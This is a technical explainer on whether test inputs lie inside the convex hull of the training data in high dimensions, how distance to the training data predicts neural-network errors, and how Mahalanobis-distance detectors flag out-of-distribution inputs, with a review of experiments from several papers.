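Another common model of data is a Gaussian cloud, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve. *Absorption probabilities for Gaussian polytopes, and regular spherical simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) gives an exact formula for the chance that a new point from the cloud falls outside the hull of N earlier ones. It also recovers Wendel's older result that, in d dimensions, the chance that the hull misses the cloud's centre equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This chance is exactly one half when N = 2d, so 1,024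 points give an even chance of enclosing the centre in 512 dimensions.

New points are far from the centre, though. If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, it adds about 1 to the squared length of a typical point, so in 512 dimensions a new point is about √512, or 22.6, from the centre. The training points' positions along the direction of that new point follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the largest of 50,000 draws from this curve is usually a little over 4. A hyperplane perpendicular to this direction and 10 units from the centre, on the new point's side, therefore almost certainly separates the new point from all 50,000 training points.

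### What Bárány and Füredi proved

Balestriero and colleagues begin their theoretical case with their version of a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi. It concerns a new point drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that the point is inside the convex hull of the N training points tends to one if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is below it.

Bárány (2001) summarises the original theorem as a result about n random points being in "convex position", which means that none of them is in the hull of the others. This is different from whether a new input is in the hull of the training data. The probability of convex position tends to one when n is below 2^(d/2)/d and to zero when n is above d × 2^(d/2).

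The first half implies something about a new point, because if all the points, including the new one, are almost certainly in convex position, then the new one is almost certainly outside the hull of the others. The second half implies very little about a new point, because convex position fails even if only one point in a million is inside the hull of the others. In 30 dimensions, for example, d × 2^(d/2) is 983,040. By Elekes's inequality, a new point has at most a 0.09% chance of being inside the hull of that many points, although the number is far above the threshold at which the probability tends to one in Balestriero and colleagues' version.

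The 2^(d/2) comes from the same inequality. Each of the N points has at most an N/2^d chance of being in the hull of the others, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most N²/2^d. When N is 2^(d/2)/d, this bound equals 1/d², which shrinks to zero as d grows. The birthday problem is similar, in that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday, but a particular newcomer probably doesn't share one with any of them.

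Correcting the theorem strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion. For a ball, the amount of data needed for a typical new point to land inside the hull grows faster than any exponential in the dimension, which is more than they stated.

### A curve that escapes its own hull

Balestriero and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by simulation, with 500,000 trials for each estimate. Laura Ruis, who reproduced the first simulation in a blog post, read from their plot for Gaussian data that a new point had an even chance of being inside the convex hull with about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. The number needed nearly doubled with each extra dimension.

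Even when data has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few coordinates are enough to describe it locally, the number of training points needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the surrounding space. This happened in the second simulation, which drew its data from a curve that wound through all the dimensions of the space. The curve's intrinsic dimension was only 1. The result is relevant to images because most combinations of pixel values look like noise, so real photographs may also occupy a thin, curved surface with a low intrinsic dimension.

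A circle is an even more extreme case. The hull of any set of points on a circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so a new point on the circle is always outside the hull, however many training points there are. But with 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, a new point is never more than 0.000005 from the hull, and its position along the circle is between two training points. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that most deep-learning predictions are probably like this, outside the hull but close to interpolation along the surface.

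The third simulation placed a four-dimensional Gaussian cloud in spaces of increasing dimension, and this time the extra dimensions made no difference. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that the important number is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data. That dimension is two for the circle and the full dimension of the space for the winding curve.

A low-dimensional flat space helps only if the data lie in it exactly. Stretching or squashing a space, short of flattening it completely, never moves a point into or out of a hull, because the same weighted average of the training points still gives the new point. Suppose a cloud in 512 dimensions has a width of 1 in four directions and one millionth in the other 508. The data would look four-dimensional, but new points would fall outside the hull exactly as often as if the cloud were equally wide in every direction.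 A little noise in every direction is therefore enough to remove the advantage.

### Test images in pixels and features

For real images, Balestriero and colleagues measured the share of test images inside the convex hull of the training images as they increased the number of pixel values per image. They did this with central patches and with smoothed, shrunken copies of the whole image. In MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, the share fell roughly exponentially and became negligible well before they reached the full number of pixel values.

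They then tested 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen features at a time from the 512 features of a ResNet-18. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull, both for a network trained on ImageNet and for one with random weights.

| Images | Network | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| MNIST | untrained | 94% | 21% | 0% |
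| CIFAR | trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | untrained | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |

A point outside the hull on 30 features must also be outside it on all 512, because any weighted average of training points that matches a point on all 512 features also matches it on those 30. The 30-feature results therefore imply that at least 99% of the ImageNet test images are outside the hull in the trained network's full feature space. A point inside the hull on a few features can still be outside it on the full set, so the 90% inside on 10 features gives no reason to think that any are inside on 512.

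The share of images inside the hull depended mostly on the number of features. Training the network made little difference on CIFAR and ImageNet. It seems to have increased the share on MNIST, but those figures varied a lot with the choice of features (the 52% has a spread of 17 points either way).

The results also show that the ball is only a rough model of real data. With a million training points spread uniformly through a ball in 30 dimensions, at most 0.09% of new points would fall inside the hull. For ImageNet images, the figure was 1% with the trained network and 22% when Balestriero and colleagues replaced the network with a random linear projection of the pixels. Images must be distributed quite differently from points spread evenly through a ball, so the measurements are better evidence about images than the theorem is.

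Two-dimensional plots of a feature space can easily make points outside the hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular visualisation methods to reduce all the corners of an eight-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to be surrounded by other corners. A new input that appears in the middle of a training cluster on such a plot may well be outside the hull in the original space.

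### How far outside the hull images lie

Yousefzadeh's measurements use the full spaces instead of selected coordinates. All the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 were outside the hull, both in pixel space and after a wavelet transform, which describes an image by its patterns at different scales. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, every test image was also outside the hull at two late layers, one with 4,096 activations and the next with only 64. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports the same for CIFAR-100 and some collections of medical images.

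Every test image is outside the hull, so only distance to the hull can distinguish them. In pixel space, the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two training images. Yousefzadeh calls this a moderate degree of extrapolation.

Dividing by the diameter makes these distances look small, however, because the diameter was 13,621, close to the maximum possible distance of 14,134 between an all-black and an all-white image of this size. The average distance between two training images was only 4,838. The farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull, or 72% of that average. Spread evenly over the image, this would change each pixel value by about 63 on a scale of 0 to 255. At the other extreme, an image whose distance from the hull was 1% of the diameter would need a change of about 2.5 per pixel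 value, which would be hard to see.

When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of all the images, the test images were still outside the hull but much farther from it than the original photographs were, and uniformly random points were farther still. Photographs are closer to the hull because they resemble one another. The test photographs were also considerably closer to the hull than to any single training photograph, since a blend of several images can match a test image better than any one of them can.

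The part of an image that lies outside the hull can affect how a network classifies it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the pixel-space hull, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. Most of the replacements looked vague, and a person would have struggled to classify them too. The network had learned from sharp photographs, so some of the drop may be due to blur from averaging images.

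Distance to the hull also depends on the space. The CIFAR-10 images farthest from the hull in pixel space were mostly white or mostly black, because those are the extremes of the brightness scale. In the 64-dimensional feature space, Yousefzadeh and Mollick thought the farthest images might lack similar examples in the training set. If either distance is useful as a warning, the one in feature space seems the better candidate, but these examples don't show whether it identifies wrong answers.

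### Hulls outside image classification

The same problem arises in atomistic modeling, where networks predict the energy of a group of atoms from many numbers that describe the atoms' arrangement. *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021) found that the inputs almost always fell outside the training hull, "contrary to popular assumptions". It proposed using the density of training points around an input to decide where a model's predictions are accurate. A review of the field, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), still lists the hull as a way to identify in-distribution inputs, but warns that in high dimensions it classifies most points as out-of-distribution.

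*Probing out of distribution generalization in machine learning* (2025), a more recent paper on materials, reports that most tests of out-of-distribution generalisation "reflect interpolation, not true extrapolation". Here "interpolation" means that most of the test materials lie in regions that the training data cover well. This does not contradict the earlier work, because a point can be in such a region and still be outside the hull, like the new point on the circle.

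Hull measurements can be more informative when there are only a few points and some of them lie inside the hull. *Mochi* (2026), which studies models for network data such as citations between papers, represented each class by a single point, called a prototype. It measured the distance from each prototype to the hull of all the others, and in three datasets it found several prototypes very close to that hull or inside it.

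Some classifiers score each class by the dot product of the input with the class's prototype. If one prototype lies in the convex hull of the others, it is a weighted average of them, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and can never exceed the highest of them. The classifier will therefore never choose that class outright, and can misclassify inputs that belong to it.

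## Does leaving the convex hull make errors more likely?

Being outside the convex hull of the training data is almost no evidence that a network's answer is wrong. All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull, yet a good network classifies more than 9,000 of them correctly. Hull membership would give every image the same score, so its AUROC for detecting errors would be 0.5. The distance from a new input to the nearest training examples predicts errors better, though there are exceptions.

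Because no test images fall inside the hull, we can't check whether images inside have a lower error rate than images outside. This makes it hard to rule out completely that leaving the hull makes errors more likely. We can avoid this problem by measuring how far outside the hull each image is, or by using a space with fewer dimensions, where some images fall inside.

### What counts as extrapolation

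Balestriero and colleagues concluded that whether a sample is inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises. They reasoned that extrapolation is not necessarily something to avoid, because some deployed models outperform people while almost always extrapolating. This is a good argument against the idea that leaving the hull is enough to cause failure, but it does not settle whether errors become more common further from the hull.

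Yousefzadeh distinguishes two levels of extrapolation. A shoe classifier extrapolates moderately when it classifies a new shoe whose photograph is outside the hull, which is normal. It goes beyond its scope if someone asks it to find tumours in liver scans, which is a problem for OOD detection. Yousefzadeh doesn't draw an exact line between the two, partly because harmless changes, such as moving a cat across the picture, can move an image far in pixel space.

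On this view, a network's accuracy depends on how its decision boundaries continue past the hull, where no training examples constrain them. Distance to a hull can still be informative. Yousefzadeh cites an earlier experiment that described MNIST digits with 100 wavelet features and measured each test digit's distance to the hull of every class. Those distances predicted the correct label for more than 98.5% of the test digits.

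There is also some evidence that networks do worse as inputs get further from the training hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick describe experiments from 2020 in which Webb and colleagues found this tendency in networks tested on visual analogies, using simple shapes that varied in brightness, size and position. A hull can cover a substantial part of the space when so few properties vary, so this result may not carry over to photographs.

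François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, argued in a 2017 blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, that deep networks achieve only "local generalization". Their answers, he wrote, quickly stop making sense when inputs differ even slightly from the training data, whereas humans can handle new situations with little or no new data.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* recounts a simple example of this kind of failure from Gary Marcus. He trained a small network only on even numbers to output whatever number it received. It worked on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones.

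Whether an odd number counts as extrapolation here depends on how we write it. On a number line, 7 is between 6 and 8, so it is inside the convex hull of the even numbers. If we write numbers in binary and treat each digit as a coordinate, every even number has a 0 in the last place, and so does any weighted average of even numbers. Since 7 is 111 in binary, it is outside the hull.

Chollet later suggested that the relevant kind of interpolation happens on the "latent manifold", a curved surface of low intrinsic dimension that natural data may lie on and that a network learns to unfold.

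### Testing hull membership against distance

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for such a surface in convolutional networks and in multilayer perceptrons, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The networks were trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied in width or depth, but all had 128 activations in the penultimate layer.

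For each network, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a second network that compressed the 128 activations into 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then tried to reconstruct the activations from those numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot then fed the reconstructed activations into the original network's final layer. If accuracy stayed the same, that many numbers were enough. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, this procedure found the right dimension.

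Eight dimensions, and sometimes only four, were enough to preserve the accuracy of the real networks, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. Nearly all test images were inside the training hull in 2, 4 and 8 dimensions, and about half were in 16. Bonnasse-Gahot concluded that these networks do interpolate, even by the hull definition, if we measure in the space underlying the activations.

The 16-dimensional space had enough images on each side of the hull's surface to compare them. Bonnasse-Gahot fitted a logistic regression, which in this case has the form

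log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · distance + β₂ · inside + β₃ · distance · inside

Here p is the probability that the network classifies an image correctly, "distance" is the distance to the nearest training example, and "inside" is 1 for images inside the hull and 0 for the rest. The last term lets the effect of distance differ inside and outside the hull.

Distance from the training data predicted correct classification better than hull membership did, with closer images more likely to be classified correctly. Being inside the hull also helped for the perceptrons trained on MNIST, but this effect was unreliable across the other networks and distance measures. Images inside the hull tended to be closer to the training data, so hull membership on its own could look useful just because it is a rough measure of distance. Both inside and outside the hull, correctly classified images were closer to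 the training data than misclassified ones.

The perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 did not follow this pattern for some distance measures. Bonnasse-Gahot points out that these networks performed poorly, and that the link between distance and correctness was generally stronger in better networks. If poor performance explains the exception, a monitor based on distance would be least reliable in the networks that make the most mistakes.

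The regression also doesn't show how well a monitor could detect errors from distance. Bonnasse-Gahot reported the statistical significance of each term, but with 10,000 test images even a weak effect can be highly significant. One distance measure used the nearest training example of the correct class, and a monitor would not have the correct label. The regression also left out the network's confidence. An image in the gap between two clusters is both far from the training examples and close to a decision boundary, so distance may partly measure the same thing as the margin.

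### Fewer dimensions put more points inside

The share of images inside the hull is weaker evidence than the distance result, because it can rise just because the number of dimensions falls. An affine map, which multiplies a point by a matrix and adds a constant, preserves weighted averages, so it never moves a point out of the hull. It can move a point into the hull only if it loses dimensions. In the earlier example, (3, 3) was outside the hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). If we drop the second coordinate, the point becomes 3 and the training points become 0, 4 and 0, so the point is now inside the hull.

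Nonlinear maps can move points either way, and a single ReLU layer is enough to do both:

- Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1 and the new input is −5, which is outside. A unit that replaces negative values with zero turns −5 into 0, which is inside.
- Suppose the training inputs are −1 and 1 and the new input is 0, which is inside. Two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) turn the training inputs into (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the new input into (0, 0). This is outside, because the hull is the line segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

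*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses a nonlinear map of this kind to help a network learn sin(x). The training inputs run from −π to π, so an input of 7 is well outside their range. Replacing each x with the pair (sin x, cos x) puts every input on the same circle, and 7 maps to the same point as 7 − 2π, or about 0.72. Inputs from far outside the training range are now among the training data, even if most are still just outside the hull.

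Bonnasse-Gahot's figures look like the effect of dimension, since the share of points inside the hull fell from nearly all to about half when the number of dimensions doubled from 8 to 16. An autoencoder is nonlinear, though, so it could in principle move points into or out of the hull. Balestriero and colleagues found about 90% of test images inside the hull when they used 10 features of an untrained network. A similar share in 8 dimensions is therefore little evidence that a network has learned to interpolate.

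Preserving the accuracy with eight numbers is also not very surprising, because there are only ten classes. Nine weighted sums of the 128 activations (the gaps between one logit and each of the others) are enough to preserve every answer, even if the activations fill all 128 dimensions. The discarded part may still help detect errors, since Shin and Kim found useful information in what remained after they removed the main directions of variation.

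The distance result does not depend on the autoencoder, because correctly classified images were also closer to the training data than misclassified ones in the original 128 activations. The difference was larger in the more accurate networks. These results support the distance hypothesis over the hull hypothesis, at least for ordinary test images and small networks.

### How networks continue beyond their data

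Training data alone does not determine what a network should do outside the training range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* points out that infinitely many processes can agree to any chosen precision within any finite range and differ arbitrarily outside it. The network's design and training determine how it extrapolates.

A ReLU network is piecewise affine, so its output in any direction follows a straight line after the last bend. Xu and colleagues proved in 2020 that ReLU perceptrons trained by gradient descent quickly approach this linear behaviour as inputs move away from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes extrapolation in general as "asymptotic extension", in which a network continues the behaviour it had at the edge of the data.

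Their main example is a network that learns y = x² from inputs between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of 6 at x = 3, so an ideal ReLU network would continue along the line 6x − 9. The error is then

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

which is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10. In this case, leaving the hull does make errors larger, and they grow with the square of the distance.

Continuing in a straight line is correct if the true function is also straight beyond the data. The function |x| has one bend, at zero, and a ReLU network can represent it exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Rocha and colleagues report that a network trained on a range containing the bend extrapolates with essentially no error. But the training data must include every bend. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it could not learn the other forty-seven from training data that covers only three.

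Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network on x² with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, its output flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Each GELU unit is flat on one side, but a trained network contains some units that are flat on the left and others that are flat on the right, so the GELU network's output kept growing in both directions. At x = 200 it was about 1,100, while the correct answer was 40,000.

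Some networks drift towards a constant answer instead. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets, in which the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs moved towards the single answer that best fits the training data. One likely reason is normalisation layers, which keep activations within a limited range. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift more dangerous in some respects than outputs that continue in a straight line to extreme values, because an ordinary-looking answer attracts less suspicion.

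*Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) likewise finds that how well a model extrapolates depends more on its inductive bias (the kinds of function it favours) than on how well it fits the training data. A model with low error inside the training range may therefore have high error outside it.

Classifiers can tolerate larger output errors than networks that predict a quantity, because even badly wrong logits give the right answer if the correct class has the highest one. A classifier can therefore be right far outside the hull if its decision boundary continues in roughly the same direction as the true one. If the true boundary curves away, the network will misclassify inputs that fall between the two boundaries, often with high confidence.

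### Similarity between gradients

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) defines the similarity K(x, x′) between two inputs as the dot product of their parameter gradients. The gradient for an input x lists how much the network's output f(x) would change if each parameter changed slightly.

This similarity determines how much training on one input changes the answer to another. A small step of gradient descent of size η on N training examples changes the output for a new input x by approximately

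−(η / N) · [K(x, x₁)e₁ + … + K(x, x_N)e_N]

where e_n measures how the loss on example n would change if its output rose slightly. If the new input's gradient is at right angles to those of all the training examples throughout training, every term is zero, and the output stays at its random starting value. In 2020, Pedro Domingos added up these changes over the whole of training to get a formula for the final output, and Guo and colleagues extended it to the randomised training methods that people use in practice. They call this interpolation, but the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so it has nothing to do with the convex hull.

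In one experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9. Accuracy was higher for digits whose printed versions had gradients more similar to those of the training digits. For the letters M, N, U, V and A, the similarity was low for every digit. The results are encouraging, but the experiment used only ten printed images per digit and compared whole classes, so it doesn't show that gradient similarity can identify individual mistakes.

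A smaller experiment shows how two networks can behave differently on the same inputs outside the hull. Guo and colleagues trained networks with six ReLU units to learn the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. In the first network, all six units initially switched on at x = 1, so training could adjust them all. In the second, one unit switched on only at x = 2, just past the last training input. Its parameters never changed, and above x = 2 it added an untrained term to the output:

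a₆(x − 2)

where a₆ is the unit's initial output weight. The second network had a higher test error, although the correct answer was a straight line, which ReLU networks can continue perfectly.

Inputs above 2 are outside the hull for both networks, so hull membership can't distinguish the two cases. Guo and colleagues instead counted the independent directions among the training gradients, then counted again with the test gradients included. The count rose only for the second network, because the test inputs activated a unit that no training input had activated.

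In a large network, this yes-or-no test would probably flag almost every new input, as the hull test does. A network with many more parameters than training examples has many unused directions, and almost any new input's gradient will point at least slightly along one of them. A useful warning would have to measure how much of the gradient lies along these directions.

### Distant inputs with a known answer

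An input can be far from the training data even when the data contain enough information to work out the answer. Rocha and colleagues show this with the function sin(x² + y²), whose value depends only on the distance r from the origin. They trained six networks on 1,200 points with r between 1 and 2.2, then tested them on points with r between 2.2 and 4.

The sine function repeats every 2π, so anyone who identifies the formula can match many of the distant points to values in the training range. At r = 3, for example, r² is 9, and sin(9) equals sin(9 − 2π), or about sin(2.72), which is within the training range for r² of 1 to 4.84. At r = 2.5, which is closer to the training data, r² is 6.25, and subtracting 2π gives about −0.03, which is outside the range.

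By this method, the training data determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant points. These points were on average further from the nearest training example than the rest (1.16 against 0.82), so ranking by distance gave an AUROC of 0.69 in the wrong direction. A program that searched through possible formulas found the right one and answered these points almost perfectly.

The six networks did not learn the formula. Their average error was 4.43 on the points whose values the data determined and 4.21 on the others, although the true value is always between −1 and 1. A distance monitor that rejected both groups would have been right about these networks, even though some of the rejected points could have been predicted correctly with the formula.

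## How does Mahalanobis distance detect unfamiliar inputs, and when does it fail?

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation is from the nearest class average, relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. It requires no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and researchers have applied it to many kinds of network, including language models. On some image classifiers it is among the best OOD detectors, but on others that are just as accurate it can do worse than the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its success depends on which layer the representation comes from, how much representations vary in length, and the network's training data.

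### Computing the score

Setting up the detector takes one pass through the training data:

1. Run the training images through the network and record each representation.
2. Average the representations in each class c to get the class mean, μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each representation, and use all the differences d₁, …, d_N to compute one covariance matrix, S.

The covariance matrix is

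S = (1/N) · (d₁d₁ᵀ + … + d_Nd_Nᵀ)

With 512 activations, S is a 512 by 512 table of numbers. The numbers on the diagonal are the variances of the activations around their class means, and the rest show which activations tend to rise and fall together.

For a new input x, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean:

D_c²(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The smallest of these distances is the input's score. If it is above a threshold, the detector flags the input as OOD.

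Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), a variance of 4 in one feature and 0.25 in the other, and no correlation between them. A point (a, b) then has

D² = a²/4 + b²/0.25

The point (3, 0) has a D² of 2.25, and (0, 1.5) has a D² of 9. The second point is half as far from the mean in ordinary distance but much more unusual for the class, which rarely varies that much in that direction. If the class follows a bell curve in both features, about 32% of its points have a D² above 2.25 and only 1% have one above 9. A threshold of 5.99 would accept 95% of the class.

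The threshold grows with the number of features. Each feature adds 1 to the average D² of the training data, so with 512 features an ordinary point has a D² of about 512, and the 95% threshold for a normally distributed class is about 566.

Sharing one covariance matrix between all the classes helps when each class has few training images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, so with 512 features, a covariance matrix computed from one class would have no variance in at least 13 directions, and the formula would divide by zero. Pooling the classes avoids this, but it assumes that the features of every class are spread in the same way.

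### Where the formula comes from

The formula follows from assuming that each class is Gaussian, with its own mean and the shared covariance S. The probability density of class c at a representation h is then

p(h | c) = K · exp(−D_c²/2)

where K is the same for every class. The smallest D² therefore belongs to the class with the highest density at h, and a large score means that even this class rarely produces such a representation.

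The same assumption leads to the softmax. If β_c is the share of inputs that belong to class c, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | h) = β_c exp(−D_c²/2) / Σ_j β_j exp(−D_j²/2)

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

D_c² = hᵀS⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

The term hᵀS⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it cancels from the fraction. What remains is a softmax over the logits

z_c = (S⁻¹μ_c) · h + (log β_c − ½μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c)

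This is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, like the final layer of an ordinary classifier. Because of this match, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) suggested in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that the features of a trained classifier might be Gaussian too, and they built the detector on that idea. Although Gaussian classes with equal covariance lead to a softmax, a softmax classifier can have features with quite different distributions. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned test images to the class with the smallest D², and this was about as accurate as the network's own softmax.

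D² can detect inputs that the softmax misses because it keeps the term that cancels in the softmax. Suppose two equally common classes have means at 0 and 4 on a single feature with a variance of 1. An input at 1 has squared distances of 1 and 9, and the softmax gives the nearer class a probability of 98%. An input at −6 has squared distances of 36 and 100. The softmax depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which has grown from 8 to 64, so it now gives the nearer class a probability of almost 100%. But the smaller squared distance has risen from 1 to 36, so the detector would flag the input.

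### Directions with little variation

Real features are usually correlated, so the directions that matter are not the individual activations. They are the eigenvectors u_i of S, a set of directions at right angles to one another along which the training data are uncorrelated. If λ_i is the variance along u_i, then

D_c² = Σ_i (u_i · (h − μ_c))² / λ_i

A deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to D² along a direction with variance 100, and 100 along a direction with variance 0.01. A deviation of a given size therefore increases D² most along the directions with the lowest variance.

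Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how much the low-variance directions contribute. They used a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number images from SVHN as OOD inputs, and sorted the network's 512 feature directions by variance. The top nine directions accounted for about 70% of the variance, but D² computed from them alone had an AUROC of only 0.88, compared with 0.94 for the other 503 directions and for all 512 together. Ordinary distance from the mean, which gives low-variance directions no extra weight, had an AUROC of 0.89.

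Detection hardly depended on the classes either. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the ten class means with a single mean for all the training images, recomputed the covariance around it, and again got an AUROC of 0.94. The 503 low-variance directions were also enough for detection in this version, but they were nearly useless for classification, with an accuracy of 20.5%. A classifier that used only the top nine directions had an accuracy of 94.1%, as high as with all 512.

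This helps explain why the method works even though its main assumption, that all classes have the same covariance, is implausible. The final layer compares features with class weights by dot products, so each class tends to spread outwards from the origin in its own direction, and classes arranged this way can't all have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that the poor fit does little harm because it mostly affects the directions used for classification, while the detector relies mostly on the other directions. For the same reason, success on OOD inputs doesn't imply that D² will find ordinary images that the network misclassifies.

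### Several layers and tuning data

Lee and colleagues' full detector has two additions to the basic score. It first shifts every pixel of the image slightly in the direction that reduces D² to the nearest class, which tends to reduce the distance more for ordinary images than for OOD ones. It then computes a score M_l at each of several layers l, with separate means and covariances, and combines them in a weighted sum:

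α₁M₁ + … + α_LM_L

They measured each addition's contribution on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the out-of-distribution dataset. ODIN, an earlier detector, also shifts the pixels, but to raise the softmax probability.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 68% | 0.90 |
| ODIN | 13% | 0.97 |
| D², last layer only | 45% | 0.94 |
| D² with pixel shift | 8% | 0.98 |
| D² with several layers | 9% | 0.98 |
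| D² with both | 4% | 0.99 |

The basic score was better than the MSP but well behind ODIN, so the method's lead came from the additions. These require choosing the size of the pixel shift and the weight of each layer. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on validation examples, which usually means having some OOD inputs in advance. They considered this requirement a weakness of ODIN, since nobody knows beforehand which unfamiliar inputs will appear. They reported that their own detector kept its performance when they tuned it with training data alone.

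Later tests found a larger drop in AUROC on OOD collections that were not used for tuning. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested a CIFAR-100 classifier with TinyImageNet (small photographs from ImageNet) as the OOD collection. The full method's AUROC was 0.97 when they tuned it for TinyImageNet, but 0.72 when they did not. In the second case, ODIN's AUROC was 0.68, and combining ODIN with the single-mean version of D² raised the AUROC to 0.86, as one would expect if the two scores use different information.

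### Which layer to use

Most later work dropped the weighted sum and used only the last layer before the class scores. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) showed in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* that this can be a poor choice for medical images. They trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays of patients without pacemakers or other devices, then tested whether D² could detect scans with pacemakers. In a second experiment, they trained only on scans of men and used scans of women as OOD inputs. They computed D² with a separate covariance matrix for each class.

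| OOD scans | Network | MSP | D², last hidden layer | D², best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemakers | ResNet-18 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Pacemakers | VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Women | ResNet-18 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Women | VGG16 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

At the last hidden layer, D² had AUROCs barely better than guessing. The best layer did much better, but Anthony and Kamnitsas picked it after seeing the results, so its AUROCs are an upper limit on what a single layer could achieve.

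A likely explanation is that training a network to find fluid does little to preserve information about a pacemaker in its last layers. If a representation has lost that information, no distance measured there can recover it.

The best layer for detection also depended on the kind of OOD input. When Anthony and Kamnitsas added grey squares to X-rays, the early layers detected them best, but white rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Layer weights that were ideal for the squares worsened detection of the rings, and vice versa. Tuning the weights on one kind of strange input may make the detector worse on another.

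An equally weighted sum over all the layers did better than the last layer alone. With ResNet-18, leaving the last hidden layer out of the sum improved the result further, from 0.65 to 0.71 for pacemakers and from 0.64 to 0.70 for women.

Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running a separate detector at each of four depths and flagging a scan if any detector flags it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ordinary scans accepted and the share of OOD scans caught. On pacemaker scans and women's scans together, the four detectors reached 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for the best weighted sum. To get this result, they searched for thresholds that suited both kinds of OOD scan, which a hospital could not do for problems it hasn't yet seen.

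### Relative Mahalanobis distance

In 2021, Ren and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance to improve the detection of near-OOD inputs. It uses a second, "background" Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without regard to class. If D_0² is the squared distance from the overall mean, rescaled by the overall covariance, the score is

min_c (D_c² − D_0²)

Subtracting D_0² turns the score into a likelihood ratio. A high value means the representation fits the best class poorly compared with its fit to the training data as a whole. An image that is equally unusual by both standards gets a lower score than it would from D_c² alone.

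For example, suppose two equally common classes have means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both features. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance is 1 in the second feature and 10 in the first, where the gap between the class means adds 9.

| Input | D² to nearest class | D_0² | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 16 | 16.9 | −0.9 |
| (0, 0) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

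Plain D² ranks (3, 4) as the stranger input because its second feature is unusual. Relative distance ignores this feature, which is unrelated to the classes, and ranks (0, 0) as stranger because that point is halfway between the classes.

More generally, once S has rescaled the space, the subtraction cancels every direction in which the class means coincide. With ten classes, at most nine directions remain, so relative distance could lose much of the information that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful. The loss may have little effect on detection in practice, since *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.936 for both scores on five CIFAR-10 classifiers.

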